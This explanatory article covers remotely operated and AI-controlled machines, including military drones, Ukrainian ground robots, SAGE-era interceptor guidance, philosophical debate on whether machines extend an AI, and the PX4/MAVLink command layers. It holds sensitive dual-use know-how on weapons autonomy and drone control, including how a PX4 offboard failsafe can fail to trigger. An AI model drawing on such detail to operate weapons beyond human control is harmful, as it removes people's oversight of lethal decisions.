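# Remotely operated machines controlled by AI decision-makers

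## What a program needs in order to move a distant machine

A remotely operated machine is an aircraft, vehicle, vessel or robot that someone controls from another place. Bomb-disposal teams, navies, mining companies and air forces have used such machines for decades, with a person at the controls. An AI system can now do part of that person's work and might one day do nearly all of it. The system takes in the machine's sensor data, chooses its next action, and sends the command. Software in that role is an AI decision-maker, unlike software that only carries out someone else's choice.

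The platform is the machine itself. It carries sensors and effectors, which are the parts that act on the world, such as motors, a gripper or a gun. The link is the radio, satellite, optical or cable connection between the platform and whoever commands it. Ukraine's defence ministry similarly defines a typical ground robot system as a robotic platform, a ground control station, a signal relay and communications equipment, according to Focus' *Без единого пехотинца* ("Without a single infantryman").

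These parts work in a loop. The sensors deliver a reading, the decision-maker picks an action, the effectors carry it out, and the next reading reflects what the action changed. Roboticists write the choice of action as a_t = π(o_1, …, o_t), where a_t is the action at step t, o_1, …, o_t are the observations up to that step, and π is the rule for choosing the action, called the policy. A human driver's policy is the driver's skill and judgement, while an AI decision-maker's policy is a program, often a trained neural network.

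The program works in a loop, rather than sending all its instructions at once, so that it can correct errors along the way. Suppose a supply robot has to reach a dugout two kilometres to the north. An order to drive north for twenty minutes might be enough on a dry, flat field. In mud, the wheels slip and the robot drifts, and the program needs a new camera picture or position fix to detect the error while there is still time to correct it.

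Sensing and acting have to happen on the platform, because the cameras and wheels are there. Deciding can happen onboard, on a computer the platform carries, or offboard, on a computer elsewhere. An offboard decision-maker uses the link twice in each loop, first to receive the picture and then to send the order.

A program needs sensor data it can interpret, a set of commands the machine accepts, a link that can carry both (or a computer on the machine), and a controller that can turn "climb to 3,000 metres" into movements of the control surfaces. Machines built for remote operation come with nearly all of this. A drone's control station already receives images and sends orders as data, so software can replace the operator by producing the same messages. An ordinary lorry first needs motors fitted to its steering wheel and pedals.

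### What the crew of a large drone does

The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American military aircraft with a wingspan of about 20 metres, is an example of how people and a machine divide the work without an AI decision-maker. A pilot and a sensor operator sit side by side in a ground control station, often on a different continent from the aircraft. They see video from a nose camera and from a turret with daylight and infrared cameras. They also have a map showing the aircraft's position, and readings for height, speed, fuel and engine. They talk to commanders and analysts by radio and text chat.

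The pilot can fly with stick and throttle, but for much of a long flight sends coarser commands: a height to hold, a heading, a speed, or a series of map points (waypoints) to fly through. The sensor operator points the turret. If the crew fires a laser-guided missile, the pilot releases it and the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target until the missile hits.

The autopilot is a fast, simple controller on the aircraft. Many times a second, it compares the measured attitude and height with the values the pilot has set and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a route that the crew loaded beforehand. The autopilot does not choose where the camera points, and it cannot identify the object in the picture or judge whether anyone ought to shoot at it.

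The autopilot balances the aircraft from moment to moment, while the crew on the ground does the slower work of interpreting pictures, planning a route, noticing when something is odd, and agreeing with other people on what to do. A program that replaces the crew only has to do this slower work.

It is easier to estimate how much of a crew's work software could take over when the machine is a small strike drone, because the crew has only a few jobs. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, puts the crew at three to six people for a single first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that its pilot flies by looking through its camera. The crew consists of a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

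The pilot and the feed-watcher take in information and send out commands, which software can do in principle. The engineer works with explosives and a screwdriver, so a decision-making program could not do that job unless somebody also supplied a machine with hands. The commander also takes in information and issues a command, so software could do that too. In Ukraine, a person still makes the commander's decision because the armed forces want it that way. CSIS reported in March 2025 that a human remains in the loop for engagement decisions.

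CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also describes how software had taken over parts of the job of watching the video feed. Recognition software on small onboard chips had gone from spotting targets at 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in good conditions. Other programs navigated, or steered the final stretch to the target. Each program handled one function, and typically none found, selected and attacked a target on its own. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting good figures, so the ranges are a better guide to what the products can do than to what an average unit achieves with them.

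By mid-2026, unmanned systems had changed less than the publicity around military AI would suggest. CSIS wrote that most still needed a continuous link to a human operator, and that nobody had fielded a drone that operated by itself from start to finish. Yet in the same analysis, CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" and later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements can all be true only if "fully autonomous" means something less than operating alone throughout, and CSIS does not explain what it means by the term.

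### Remotely operated, automated, autonomous

Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy, and CSIS found that its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". The distinction is worth keeping because either a person or a program may make the decisions for a machine with no one aboard.

A machine is remotely operated when a person elsewhere makes its decisions while it runs. One example is a Ukrainian supply robot that a driver steers by video.

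A machine is automated when it carries out steps that people fixed in advance. An automated survey drone, for example, flies to each coordinate on a list and photographs the field there. It needs no pilot during the flight, and it will photograph the same points even if the farmer has moved the cattle.

A machine is autonomous when it receives a goal and works out how to reach it in surroundings that nobody could fully describe beforehand. NASA's Perseverance rover drives autonomously on Mars. Engineers send it a destination, and it maps the ground ahead and picks a path around the rocks. It is autonomous only in driving, since people on Earth still choose where it goes and why.

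One machine can be all of these within an hour. A Reaper, for example, is remotely operated while its pilot is steering it and automated while it flies between waypoints.

Weapons are hard to classify under this scheme. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, can detect an incoming missile, judge it a threat and fire without a human command, because a sailor would be too slow. It follows fixed rules, so it counts as automated if an autonomous machine must work out its own means. Under the Pentagon's directive, however, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which Phalanx can do in its automatic mode. Whether autonomous weapons exist therefore depends on the definition, even when people agree on what the machines do.

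### Ukraine's assaults without infantry

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainian defence industry workers that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. He said that the Russian soldiers surrendered and that Ukraine had no casualties. The ground robots included seven models, among them the Ratel, the TerMIT and the Protector, and these systems completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of the year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

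CSIS concluded that people steered the robots by hand, from a distance, in the nearest precedent for a battle fought by machines alone. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* reports that in December 2024 a sergeant of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced on television that "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment" had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Robots with machine guns fired on the defenders and cleared mines, small drones attacked from above, and the surviving machines drove back behind Ukrainian lines.

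The Decoder applies that finding to the April assault by analogy. This is not proof, since the two operations were sixteen months apart and no comparable account of the controls used in April has appeared. But what is known about Ukrainian ground robots in 2026 supports the analogy. The defence ministry reported a sustained need for trained operators in July, and the first schools for them had received certification only the year before, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), an item about unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. If the robots drove themselves, the army would presumably train fewer operators.

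A larger assault may have followed in the autumn. Russian military channels published footage of what they called an attack by 28 ground robots near Lyman, which a Ukrainian website, citing Russian material, dates to 28 October. They counted eighteen vehicles with two anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers, and eight carrying explosive charges meant to detonate on arrival. The Russians say they destroyed all of them. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian command had confirmed none of this by 6 November, so only Russian claims support the number and the outcome. The Ukrainian corps in question had described smaller, similar attacks in September, in which operators fired the robots' launchers at Russian positions and then detonated the vehicles inside the fortifications.

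Defence24 also reports that the operator of one of these machines looks through a camera mounted low on the vehicle, which shows very little of the terrain, while a reconnaissance drone supplies the view from above. When an attack uses dozens of robots, the team has to coordinate them all and keep control of them through interference. Using twenty-eight robots removes the infantry from the assault but still leaves a good deal of work for people further back.

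Ukraine's defence ministry logged 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, with a rise every month in between, according to 24 Kanal's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026) ("Ukrainian forces set a record for the use of ground robots"). The ten months add up to about 171,000 missions. Growth averaged 17 percent a month, but slowed to 13 percent in September and 10 percent in October. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that by August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots since the start of the year, almost twice as many as in all of 2025.

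The vast majority of these missions are supply runs. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes robots bringing up ammunition and water, and sometimes taking a wounded soldier back, because Russian drones have made the strip behind the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to log each one. Failed trips earn nothing, so the mission counts don't show how many robots never arrived. The counts measure how much an army can do by remote control, and would be the same if none of the robots used AI.

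### The American command for autonomous warfare

Governments nonetheless expect software to take over more of the work, and are spending accordingly. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. According to CSIS, the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the US armed forces. It would join eleven existing combatant commands, the newest created in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a four-star command for robotic warfare in its draft of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators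 want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

The word "creates" was premature, because two weeks later the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advising companies that might sell to the new body, wrote that the command "remains a concept". Hegseth had signed a memorandum starting Project Agincourt, a planning effort with a deadline of 1 October 2027. A small Pentagon office under Owen West, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project, and the Army, Navy and Air Force appear set to keep most of the buying. The president can establish a combatant command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). In October, Hegseth added that each service would set up its own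 component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The command's role is still in dispute. Combatant commands normally operate forces, but Hegseth has described this one mainly as a buyer. Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at CSIS, thinks an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services would suit the purpose better. He says it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to run drone operations for everyone, because the operators would have to work closely with the units fighting nearby while answering to someone far away. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* relays his comments from the trade outlet Defense One.

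The more immediate problem is money, because the command's start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, separate from the ordinary defence budget. The bill's passage was already in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. A Pentagon memo made public in early December calls for a plan to name a commander for the president to nominate by early January, and for work with Congress on the missing legal powers before the end of the year. By then, support for the command in the annual defence bill looked tenuous after signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

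## Part of the AI system, or a separate machine that takes its orders

The new command, if created, would buy machines for software to control. Such machines vary widely in how much they depend on the software. Some move only when a program controls every joint, while others need an order once an hour and operate on their own in between.

A direct extension is a machine whose every movement comes from the AI decision-maker's own output, and which does nothing useful without that output. A separate platform has a controller of its own, accepts orders from the AI decision-maker, and could accept them from someone or something else. A line of notation makes the difference more exact. Let m be the latest message from the decision-maker, o_t the readings of the machine's own sensors at moment t, and u_t the signals that reach its motors. The controller on the machine is then a rule c, with

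u_t = c(m, o_t)

In a pure direct extension, c copies the message into motor signals, and the machine's own readings change nothing. In a separate platform, c relies heavily on those readings, so a single message ("fly to this point") leads to thousands of different motor signals as the wind shifts and the battery drains. Most machines fall somewhere between the two, since even a cheap servo motor compares its current angle with its target angle.

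In a third arrangement, the AI chooses what the machine should do and a person operates it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes Gospel, an Israeli program that processes drone footage and intercepted communications, then proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel says a human operator must approve every destructive action, after which the coordinates go to a suitable weapon. If that weapon is a remotely piloted drone, at least two people, the operator and the pilot, must act before the program's output affects the drone's movement.

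The machine in this arrangement is plainly a separate platform, because a human controls it. The human is harder to classify. A pilot who questions the target and picks the route is making decisions, but one who follows arrows on a screen is only carrying them out, as a servo would. Wood and colleagues also worry that a program that recommends targets may let the people who approve them hand over the most serious part of the decision while formally still making it.

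### The four tests

One test is whether the processor that turns sensor readings into decisions is onboard or offboard. A machine with an offboard processor loses its decision-maker whenever the link goes down, while one with an onboard processor carries its decision-maker with it. This test can't settle the matter alone, because a program can control a separate machine's every movement from a computer inside it. Wood and colleagues report that the German firm Helsing recently gave its Centaur software full control of flight and air combat in a Saab Gripen-E fighter, against a second Gripen with a pilot, while a human on board supervised. A human pilot could also fly the jet that Centaur controlled, so by another test it was a separate platform.

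The link test is to disconnect the decision-maker and time how long the machine keeps doing something useful. A drone that hovers until its battery is empty is safe while it hovers but isn't useful, so that time doesn't count. The result can range from seconds to hours, which suggests that a yes-or-no answer to whether the machine is part of the AI system will lose information.

A takeover test checks whether another controller could command the machine without anyone rebuilding it. That depends mostly on whether the new controller can send messages in the right format. If the link is encrypted, the controller also needs the key. Keys can be transferred, so encryption shows who has permission to command the machine and very little about how the machine works.

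The remaining test is how much the messages leave for the machine's own controller to decide. A motor command moves one part ("elbow to 40 degrees"). A waypoint or course sets where the whole machine goes. An objective, such as "photograph every lorry in this valley", specifies only a result, so the controller has to work out the route, the timing and the choice of lorries.

### SAGE and its interceptors

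People had to answer these questions as early as the 1950s, for computers that filled a floor of a building. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an American network of computers for air defence against Soviet bombers. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* counts 23 linked sites across the United States and Canada. The network became fully operational in 1963, and some sites stayed in use until 1982.

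According to *Sage*, a late-1950s paper by its designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, each SAGE computer contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and ran a program of 75,000 instructions. Radars sent it data automatically over telephone lines. It tracked every aircraft in its sector and generated guidance for the interceptors and missiles. More than a hundred officers and airmen sat at consoles in each centre and decided which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to commit against them. SAGE therefore made only the steering decisions, and it followed fixed rules, but no person had to work out the heading.

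The F-106 Delta Dart, a jet interceptor with one pilot, received its orders by data link. MOW, jimpadgett and colleagues (2009) worked out how this was done on a forum for people who had flown or serviced the aircraft. Most of the detail comes from a man who had worked on its onboard computer, the MA-1. He was writing decades later and corrected his own expansion of the link's acronym within a day, but his account is specific enough to apply the tests to, and it fits the designers' paper.

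In "close control", one of two ways SAGE could control the F-106, the ground computer calculated a speed, altitude and heading. The aircraft's receiver checked that the message was valid and correctly addressed, and the MA-1 passed the values to the autopilot, which changed altitude and heading without the pilot. The autopilot did not control the throttle, so the pilot moved it by hand to reach the speed SAGE had ordered.

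In "modified close control", SAGE also sent detailed information about the target, and the MA-1 calculated the tactics and the course. A cockpit switch between a maximum-range and a minimum-time attack determined how the aircraft approached in this mode, but had no effect in close control, where the calculations happened on the ground. So the same aircraft, on the same link, could move from being part of the system towards being a separate machine when SAGE sent a different kind of message.

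The aircraft became even more independent of the ground system at the end of an interception. Once the pilot had locked the radar onto the bomber, the system suspended all data from the ground while the MA-1 ran the attack. The pilot still had to arm the weapon and pull the trigger. Afterwards, the pilot could restore the data link for guidance home.

The computer's response time helps to explain this division of labour. The designers, Everett and colleagues, put it at several seconds for the fastest tasks, including weapons guidance. An aircraft at the speed of sound covers about a kilometre in three seconds. A computer that slow could direct a jet towards the right area, but it could not have kept the wings level, and it would have guided the jet poorly in the last moments before firing.

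The F-106 was a separate platform by the link test. It had a pilot, and if the ground data stopped, a cockpit indicator showed either that the computer was working by dead reckoning or that the target information was more than a minute old. It was also separate by the takeover test, because the pilot could tune the receiver to any of 26 preset channels and neighbouring SAGE centres passed tracks to one another as aircraft crossed between sectors. Under close control, the aircraft looks like an extension of the ground system only when we ask where the computing happened, and even then the ground sent courses and altitudes rather than commands to move the control surfaces.

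SAGE also guided the Bomarc, a long-range anti-aircraft missile. In August 1958 a SAGE computer in New York State steered one launched from Cape Canaveral, Florida. Ground control guided the missile close to its target, where a seeker inside the missile took over, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Boeing CIM-10A "BOMARC"*. The Bomarc depended on SAGE far more than the F-106 did, because it had no pilot to take over if the guidance failed midway. But SAGE was not the only system that could control it. *CIM 10 BOMARC*, an unsigned web history, describes a test in which SAGE could not give the missile proper commands and another ground control system, the GPA-35, took control. The missile malfunctioned anyway and was lost in the Atlantic.

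### A command-guided missile, a drone and a robot arm

The Bomarc had a seeker for the final dive, but a purely command-guided missile has none, so its ground station steers it all the way. In the American Nike Ajax system of the 1950s, one radar followed the bomber and another followed the missile, while a computer on the ground calculated how the missile had to turn. The missile received orders to turn harder one way or the other, and onboard instruments converted them into fin movements. The computer also determined when to set off the warhead.

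This missile is about as close to a direct extension of its ground control system as a real weapon gets. All the computing that found the target was on the ground, and without the link the missile could not locate the bomber. Even so, a small onboard controller translated the orders, and a second ground set with the same frequency and codes could in principle have steered the missile just as well.

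The small strike drones used in the war in Ukraine can change category in flight. For most of the trip a pilot steers by video, so the drone is an extension of a person and there is no AI decision-maker. In the last stretch, onboard guidance may take over. Wood and colleagues note that TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, advertises a module that keeps the drone on target after communication fails. Once onboard guidance takes over, the drone no longer needs the link, and nobody can take control of it if the link is down. It is then following a single instruction to hit the target instead of a pilot's continuous steering.

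The module may not be an AI decision-maker. If it follows the vehicle that the pilot marked on the screen, it carries out the pilot's choice. Wood and colleagues also describe weapons whose software does decide on the final target, within limits that people set beforehand, such as anti-ship missiles that pick one vessel out of a group. Both kinds of product are called "last mile" autonomy, so a buyer could easily miss the difference.

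Suppose a model in a data centre controls a factory arm. Several times a second, the model receives a camera image and sends a new set of joint positions, and simple controllers at the joints move the arm to those positions. If the connection fails, the arm stops. The arm meets the definition of a direct extension almost in full, but it also accepts other controllers as readily as any separate platform. Without altering the arm, the factory could switch to a rival's model that produces joint positions in the same format, or have a worker operate the arm with a hand controller for the afternoon. The model could also be driving forty other arms.

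### Whether an extension is more than a tool

Philosophers have argued for decades about a question similar to whether a remotely operated machine is an extension of the AI system or just a tool. The most useful story comes from Dennett's *Where Am I?* (1978), in which the Pentagon asks the narrator to recover a warhead from deep beneath Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead's radiation harms only brains, so surgeons remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. At each nerve they cut, they fit one tiny radio on the brain's side and another on the body's. The surgeons describe the operation as "a mere stretching of the nerves", and the narrator's body walks about, eats lunch and flies to Tulsa.

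Then the radios fail one after another. He loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and his sight. When the last link breaks, his heart and lungs keep working in the tunnel, but the body is otherwise as good as dead. He had felt buried alive in Oklahoma, and he suddenly finds himself in Houston without a body.

The story suggests an argument that some machines are parts of the system that controls them, and not just things it uses:

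1. If something exchanges signals with a decision-maker continuously and in both directions, and its removal would take away some of what the whole can do, then it is a part of the decision-making system.
2. A direct extension exchanges signals with the AI decision-maker in just this way.
3. It makes no difference whether the signals travel by nerve, by wire or by radio.
4. Therefore, a direct extension is a part of the AI system.

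The second premise is a matter of fact, and for the robot arm it is true. The other two need defending.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) offer support for the first view in *The Extended Mind*, where they argue for an "active externalism" in which the surroundings can help drive thought. They rely on the idea of parity, which holds that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers the address and walks there. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd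 Street even before he looked up the address.

The obvious objection is that the first premise is too broad. A driver and a car exchange signals continuously, and the driver can't do 100 kilometres an hour without the car, yet few people would call the car part of the driver. Something can constantly influence a system without being part of it. Even Clark and Chalmers don't count everything that a person uses. An unsigned summary, also called *The Extended Mind*, lists their four conditions for a belief outside the head. Otto must have the notebook with him and regularly rely on it (constancy), be able to get at the information easily (accessibility), and trust it without checking (automatic endorsement). The information must also be there because he accepted it at some earlier time (prior endorsement). The last condition is the most doubtful, since people believe plenty of things that they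 never consciously accepted.

The conditions fit sensors and memory better than motors. SAGE's radars come close to meeting the first two, since they reported to the computer automatically and around the clock. The interceptors, which SAGE directed only for the length of a mission, do not. A model controlling a robot arm can easily get the camera picture while the connection holds, and it may well act on the picture without checking it. But a model that drives forty arms doesn't rely on any one of them as Otto relies on his notebook.

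Parity is also little help with effectors. It concerns processes that would count as thinking if they happened in the head, and a gripper closing on a cup would not count as thinking anywhere. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the case for the extended mind into a claim about processing, illustrated by a calculator that someone always carries, and a more contentious claim about beliefs. An onboard computer that keeps a map for the AI might qualify as part of its mind under either claim, but a wheel would not, so it is at most part of the system's body.

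The third premise is the surgeons' claim about stretched nerves. Dennett's narrator notices a flaw in it. When his brain and body are more than a few miles apart, signals arrive so late that he can barely follow a moving object with his eyes. The story exaggerates this delay. A radio signal covers the 700 or so kilometres between Houston and Tulsa in under three milliseconds, while a nerve signal takes around twenty to get from the brain to the hand. But real links add other delays, and opponents jam them, so the premise is true of a short, reliable link and becomes less true as the link gets slower or easier to break.

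Other critics accept the whole argument but find it unexciting. Hardly anyone would deny that a radio circuit belongs to the system if it does exactly what a severed nerve did, but this tells us nothing about looser cases such as notebooks and drones. More conservative philosophers add that describing all the same facts as a mind making clever use of its surroundings explains them just as well. Chalmers takes the bolder view in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, writing that his iPhone is not wholly his tool, since parts of it have become parts of him.

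For machines under AI control, the conservatives seem to have the stronger case. "Extension" is more specific than "tool", because a hammer, a robot arm and a survey drone that navigates by itself are all tools, but only the arm stops when its controller stops sending commands. The extra meaning is how tightly the machine depends on its controller, which the four tests already measure. It is hard to see how also calling the arm part of the AI's mind would change what anyone expects the arm to do.

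Whether the arm is part of the AI system might still matter for blame, whatever the arm does. Dennett's narrator wonders what would happen if he robbed a bank in California while his brain sat in Texas. He might be a California felon whose brain is out of state, or a Texas felon with "an accomplice of sorts" in California. Dennett leaves the question open, but "accomplice" seems the wrong word for a body that receives nerve signals and has nothing onboard that could refuse. The word would better fit the pilot of an F-106, who could choose not to pull the trigger. The comparison depends on whether anything at the far end can choose, and we can find that out without first deciding where a mind ends.

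The end of the story is also relevant to the takeover test. Before the mission, the scientists had built a computer duplicate of the narrator's brain, called Hubert, and fed it the same signals from the body. In the text printed in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1985), the outputs of brain and program stayed identical for weeks. Later the narrator gets a new body with a switch that transfers control between the two, and he notices no difference when he flips it. *The Mind's I*, a reader's retelling, quotes the moment when the two no longer match, and the controller that has been waiting its turn suddenly speaks after two miserable weeks. So even a body that depends completely on its controller can change controllers, and for a long time nobody watching it could have told which one was in control.

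### A matter of degree, on more than one scale

The table shows that the four tests don't all sort the cases into the same two groups, so no single line divides extensions from platforms.

| Machine | Where the steering is computed | Once the link fails | Who else could take control | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-106, close control | On the ground | The pilot flies on | The pilot, or another centre | Speed, altitude, heading |
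| F-106, modified close control | Onboard, from ground data about the target | The pilot flies on | The pilot, or another centre | Target data as well as courses |
| Bomarc, before its seeker takes over | On the ground | It probably misses | Another ground system, by one account | Steering commands |
| Nike Ajax | On the ground | It can't find the target | A matching ground set, in principle | Orders to turn |
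| Strike drone, before handover | In the pilot's head | The attack fails, unless guidance takes over | Anyone with the right radio and settings | Stick movements |
| Strike drone, after handover | Onboard | It completes the attack | Nobody, if the link is down | One target |
| Robot arm | In a data centre | It stops | Any program or person using the same format | Joint positions |
| The body under Tulsa | In Houston | Heart and lungs continue | The duplicate program | Nerve signals |

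The columns are related. A machine whose computing is elsewhere usually does badly without a link, and a machine that receives detailed commands usually has little onboard to replace them with. But a machine can be far along one scale and near the start of another. The F-106 in close control had its steering computed on the ground but could carry on without it. The arm and the body under Tulsa depend completely on a controller, but each could get a new one with no change to its own parts. Each column also has steps in between, so the distinction is a matter of degree, and two of the machines change rows during a single flight.

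Which scale to use depends on the question. Someone who plans to jam a machine needs to know what it does without its link, and for how long. Where the computing happens matters more to someone choosing a target, because a strike on one data centre could stop every arm that depends on it, whereas drones with onboard guidance have to be stopped one at a time. It also matters to anyone who loses a machine, because the wreck may contain the software.

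The takeover test is for both people worried about theft and owners who want to replace a faulty AI with a person within hours. The same open format helps both groups.

The level of command matters most for supervision. A person can look at a waypoint on a map and see that it lies on the wrong side of a border, but nobody can read forty sets of joint positions a second and object to a bad one. Objectives are also easy to read, but the supervisor has to guess what the machine will do to achieve them.

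## From an order in words to a turning motor

Software has to turn an order such as "search the valley" into a plan, then into separate tasks, and then into more and more detailed commands, until a circuit beside each motor sets the current.

Fury is control software from the American start-up Scout AI. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives a harmless example of its use: instead of typing "move forward 10 meters", a commander could tell Fury to "find the red vehicle". Suppose the order is "find the red vehicle and report", and the machine is a small quadcopter with a camera, waiting at the edge of a valley. The messages in the table are invented, but the rates are typical.

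| Layer | Message | How often | What produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | "Find the red vehicle and report" | Once | A person |
| Plan | Search the valley in eight strips, west to east, at 60 metres | Once, then after any surprise | A person, a planning program or a language model |
| Task | Take off. Fly to the start of strip one. Look for red vehicles. | Every few seconds or minutes | A language model or a fixed script |
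| Waypoint | A latitude, a longitude and an altitude | Every few seconds or minutes | Mission software |
| Velocity or attitude | 4 metres per second north, so lean 6 degrees forward | From twice to hundreds of times a second | Usually the autopilot |
| Motor current | Motor three at 62 percent | Hundreds of times a second or more | The autopilot and the motor's own circuit |

The upper layers vary between systems, and some systems skip one. Designers have less choice about how often the lower layers run. A quadcopter with all its motors at constant power soon tips over, so something has to correct its balance many times a second, but the plan can stay the same for ten minutes without harm.

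### From the objective to a list of waypoints

The objective leaves out where to look, how high to fly and when to give up, so the planner has to supply all of that. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, built a system that does this in stages. A language model talks with the pilot and extracts the kinds of places the flight must visit, along with any limits the pilot sets. A map service supplies the actual places. A route planner then puts them in order:

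ξ = [v_1, v_2, …, v_N]

Here v_1 is where the aircraft takes off, v_N is where it lands, and the rest are places to visit. For the red vehicle, those would be the two ends of each strip. Next, a path planner adds waypoints (p) between each pair of places, to keep the aircraft out of restricted airspace and bad weather:

π = [v_1, p_1, p_2, …, v_2, …, v_N]

Finally, a control program replaces each v with a flying procedure, such as a take-off sequence, a circle or a landing pattern, to produce a list that an autopilot can follow. The pilot can change the output of any stage before the next stage uses it.

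The language model in this system only interprets the request. Yuan and colleagues thought language models were still too limited for safety-critical flying, so they left the planning to conventional algorithms. They also proposed a five-level scale for possible future systems, in which a model takes over the route, then the path, then the execution, and at level five the whole flight.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, has given the planning itself to language models. In its ASCEND project, one software agent manages the others, another looks up information such as no-fly zones, and another draws the flight path. The researchers asked for a flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles, and back. The agents found the most direct route that kept to the altitude limits and avoided the no-fly zones. Daniel Stabile, who worked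 on the project, could not get a small, cheap model to do this and had to switch to a larger, slower one. We can't judge from one successful route how often the agents would draw a bad one.

Most small open-source drones receive the planner's output in MAVLink, a standard format for commands and sensor readings. A task in MAVLink is a single command, such as "take off" or "go to this location". A waypoint also needs a label, called the frame, to show whether its altitude is measured from sea level, the launch point or the ground directly below.

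### From a waypoint to the motors

PX4, one of the two main open-source autopilots, turns a waypoint into motor commands through a chain of controllers, which PX4's *Controller Diagrams* calls a "standard cascaded control architecture". The output of each controller is the target for the next. In its simplest form, the first one is

v* = k(p* − p)

where p* is the waypoint, p is the measured position, k is a constant and v* is the velocity to aim for. If k is 0.5 per second and the drone is 8 metres short, the controller asks for 4 metres per second. At 2 metres short it asks for only 1, so the drone slows down as it arrives.

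The next controller compares v* with the measured velocity and sets a tilt angle, because a quadcopter moves forward by tilting. Another compares that angle with the measured one and sets a rate of rotation. The last compares that rate with the gyroscope's reading and sets how much harder the motors on one side should push. Some of these controllers also add up past errors, which lets the drone hold its place in a steady wind.

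Most of the motion-sensor programs in PX4 take 1,000 readings a second and publish a combined value 250 times a second. The navigator, which handles the waypoints, runs much slower. At the lowest level, the autopilot gives each motor a number, and an electronic speed controller beside the motor rapidly switches the battery current on and off to produce the right thrust.

An outside program can join this chain at almost any point. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes a mode in which the program can send a position, a velocity, an acceleration, an attitude, a rate of rotation, or a thrust and torque, or can set the motors directly. A program that sends positions leaves the balancing to the autopilot, while one that sets the motors bypasses every control loop in PX4 and must keep the drone upright itself. As with the F-106 under SAGE, the kind of message determines whether the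 quadcopter is closer to a separate platform or a direct extension.

### The line between mission software and flight software

Mission software covers the layers from the plan to the waypoint, and flight software covers everything below. The two often run on different computers. PX4 describes a typical arrangement in which a flight controller keeps the aircraft stable and a second computer, called a companion or mission computer, does the rest. The mission software can also run on the ground or in a data centre.

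The language model and the stabilising code divide the work much as a Reaper's crew and its autopilot do, so a model that needs two seconds for each decision can still choose the next strip to search. If the model crashes, the drone stays in the air. Engineers can also replace the model every few months without retesting the stabilising code.

The flight software still has to detect when the mission software stops working. In offboard mode, PX4 must receive a signal at least twice a second showing that the mission software is running. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, PX4 leaves offboard mode and lands the drone, or does whatever else the owner has chosen. With MAVLink, the movement commands serve as this signal, so a program must keep sending the same position to make the drone hover.

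With ROS 2, a set of messaging tools that many robots use, the outside program sends its sign of life separately from its movement commands. It can therefore keep reporting that it is healthy after the commands have stopped, and PX4 won't trigger the failsafe. PX4 also can't distinguish an outside program's ROS 2 messages from its own internal ones. If the program sends commands at the wrong time, they can conflict with PX4's, with "possibly catastrophic" results. Keeping mission software separate from flight software therefore depends partly on the outside program working correctly.

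### A language model with a list of functions

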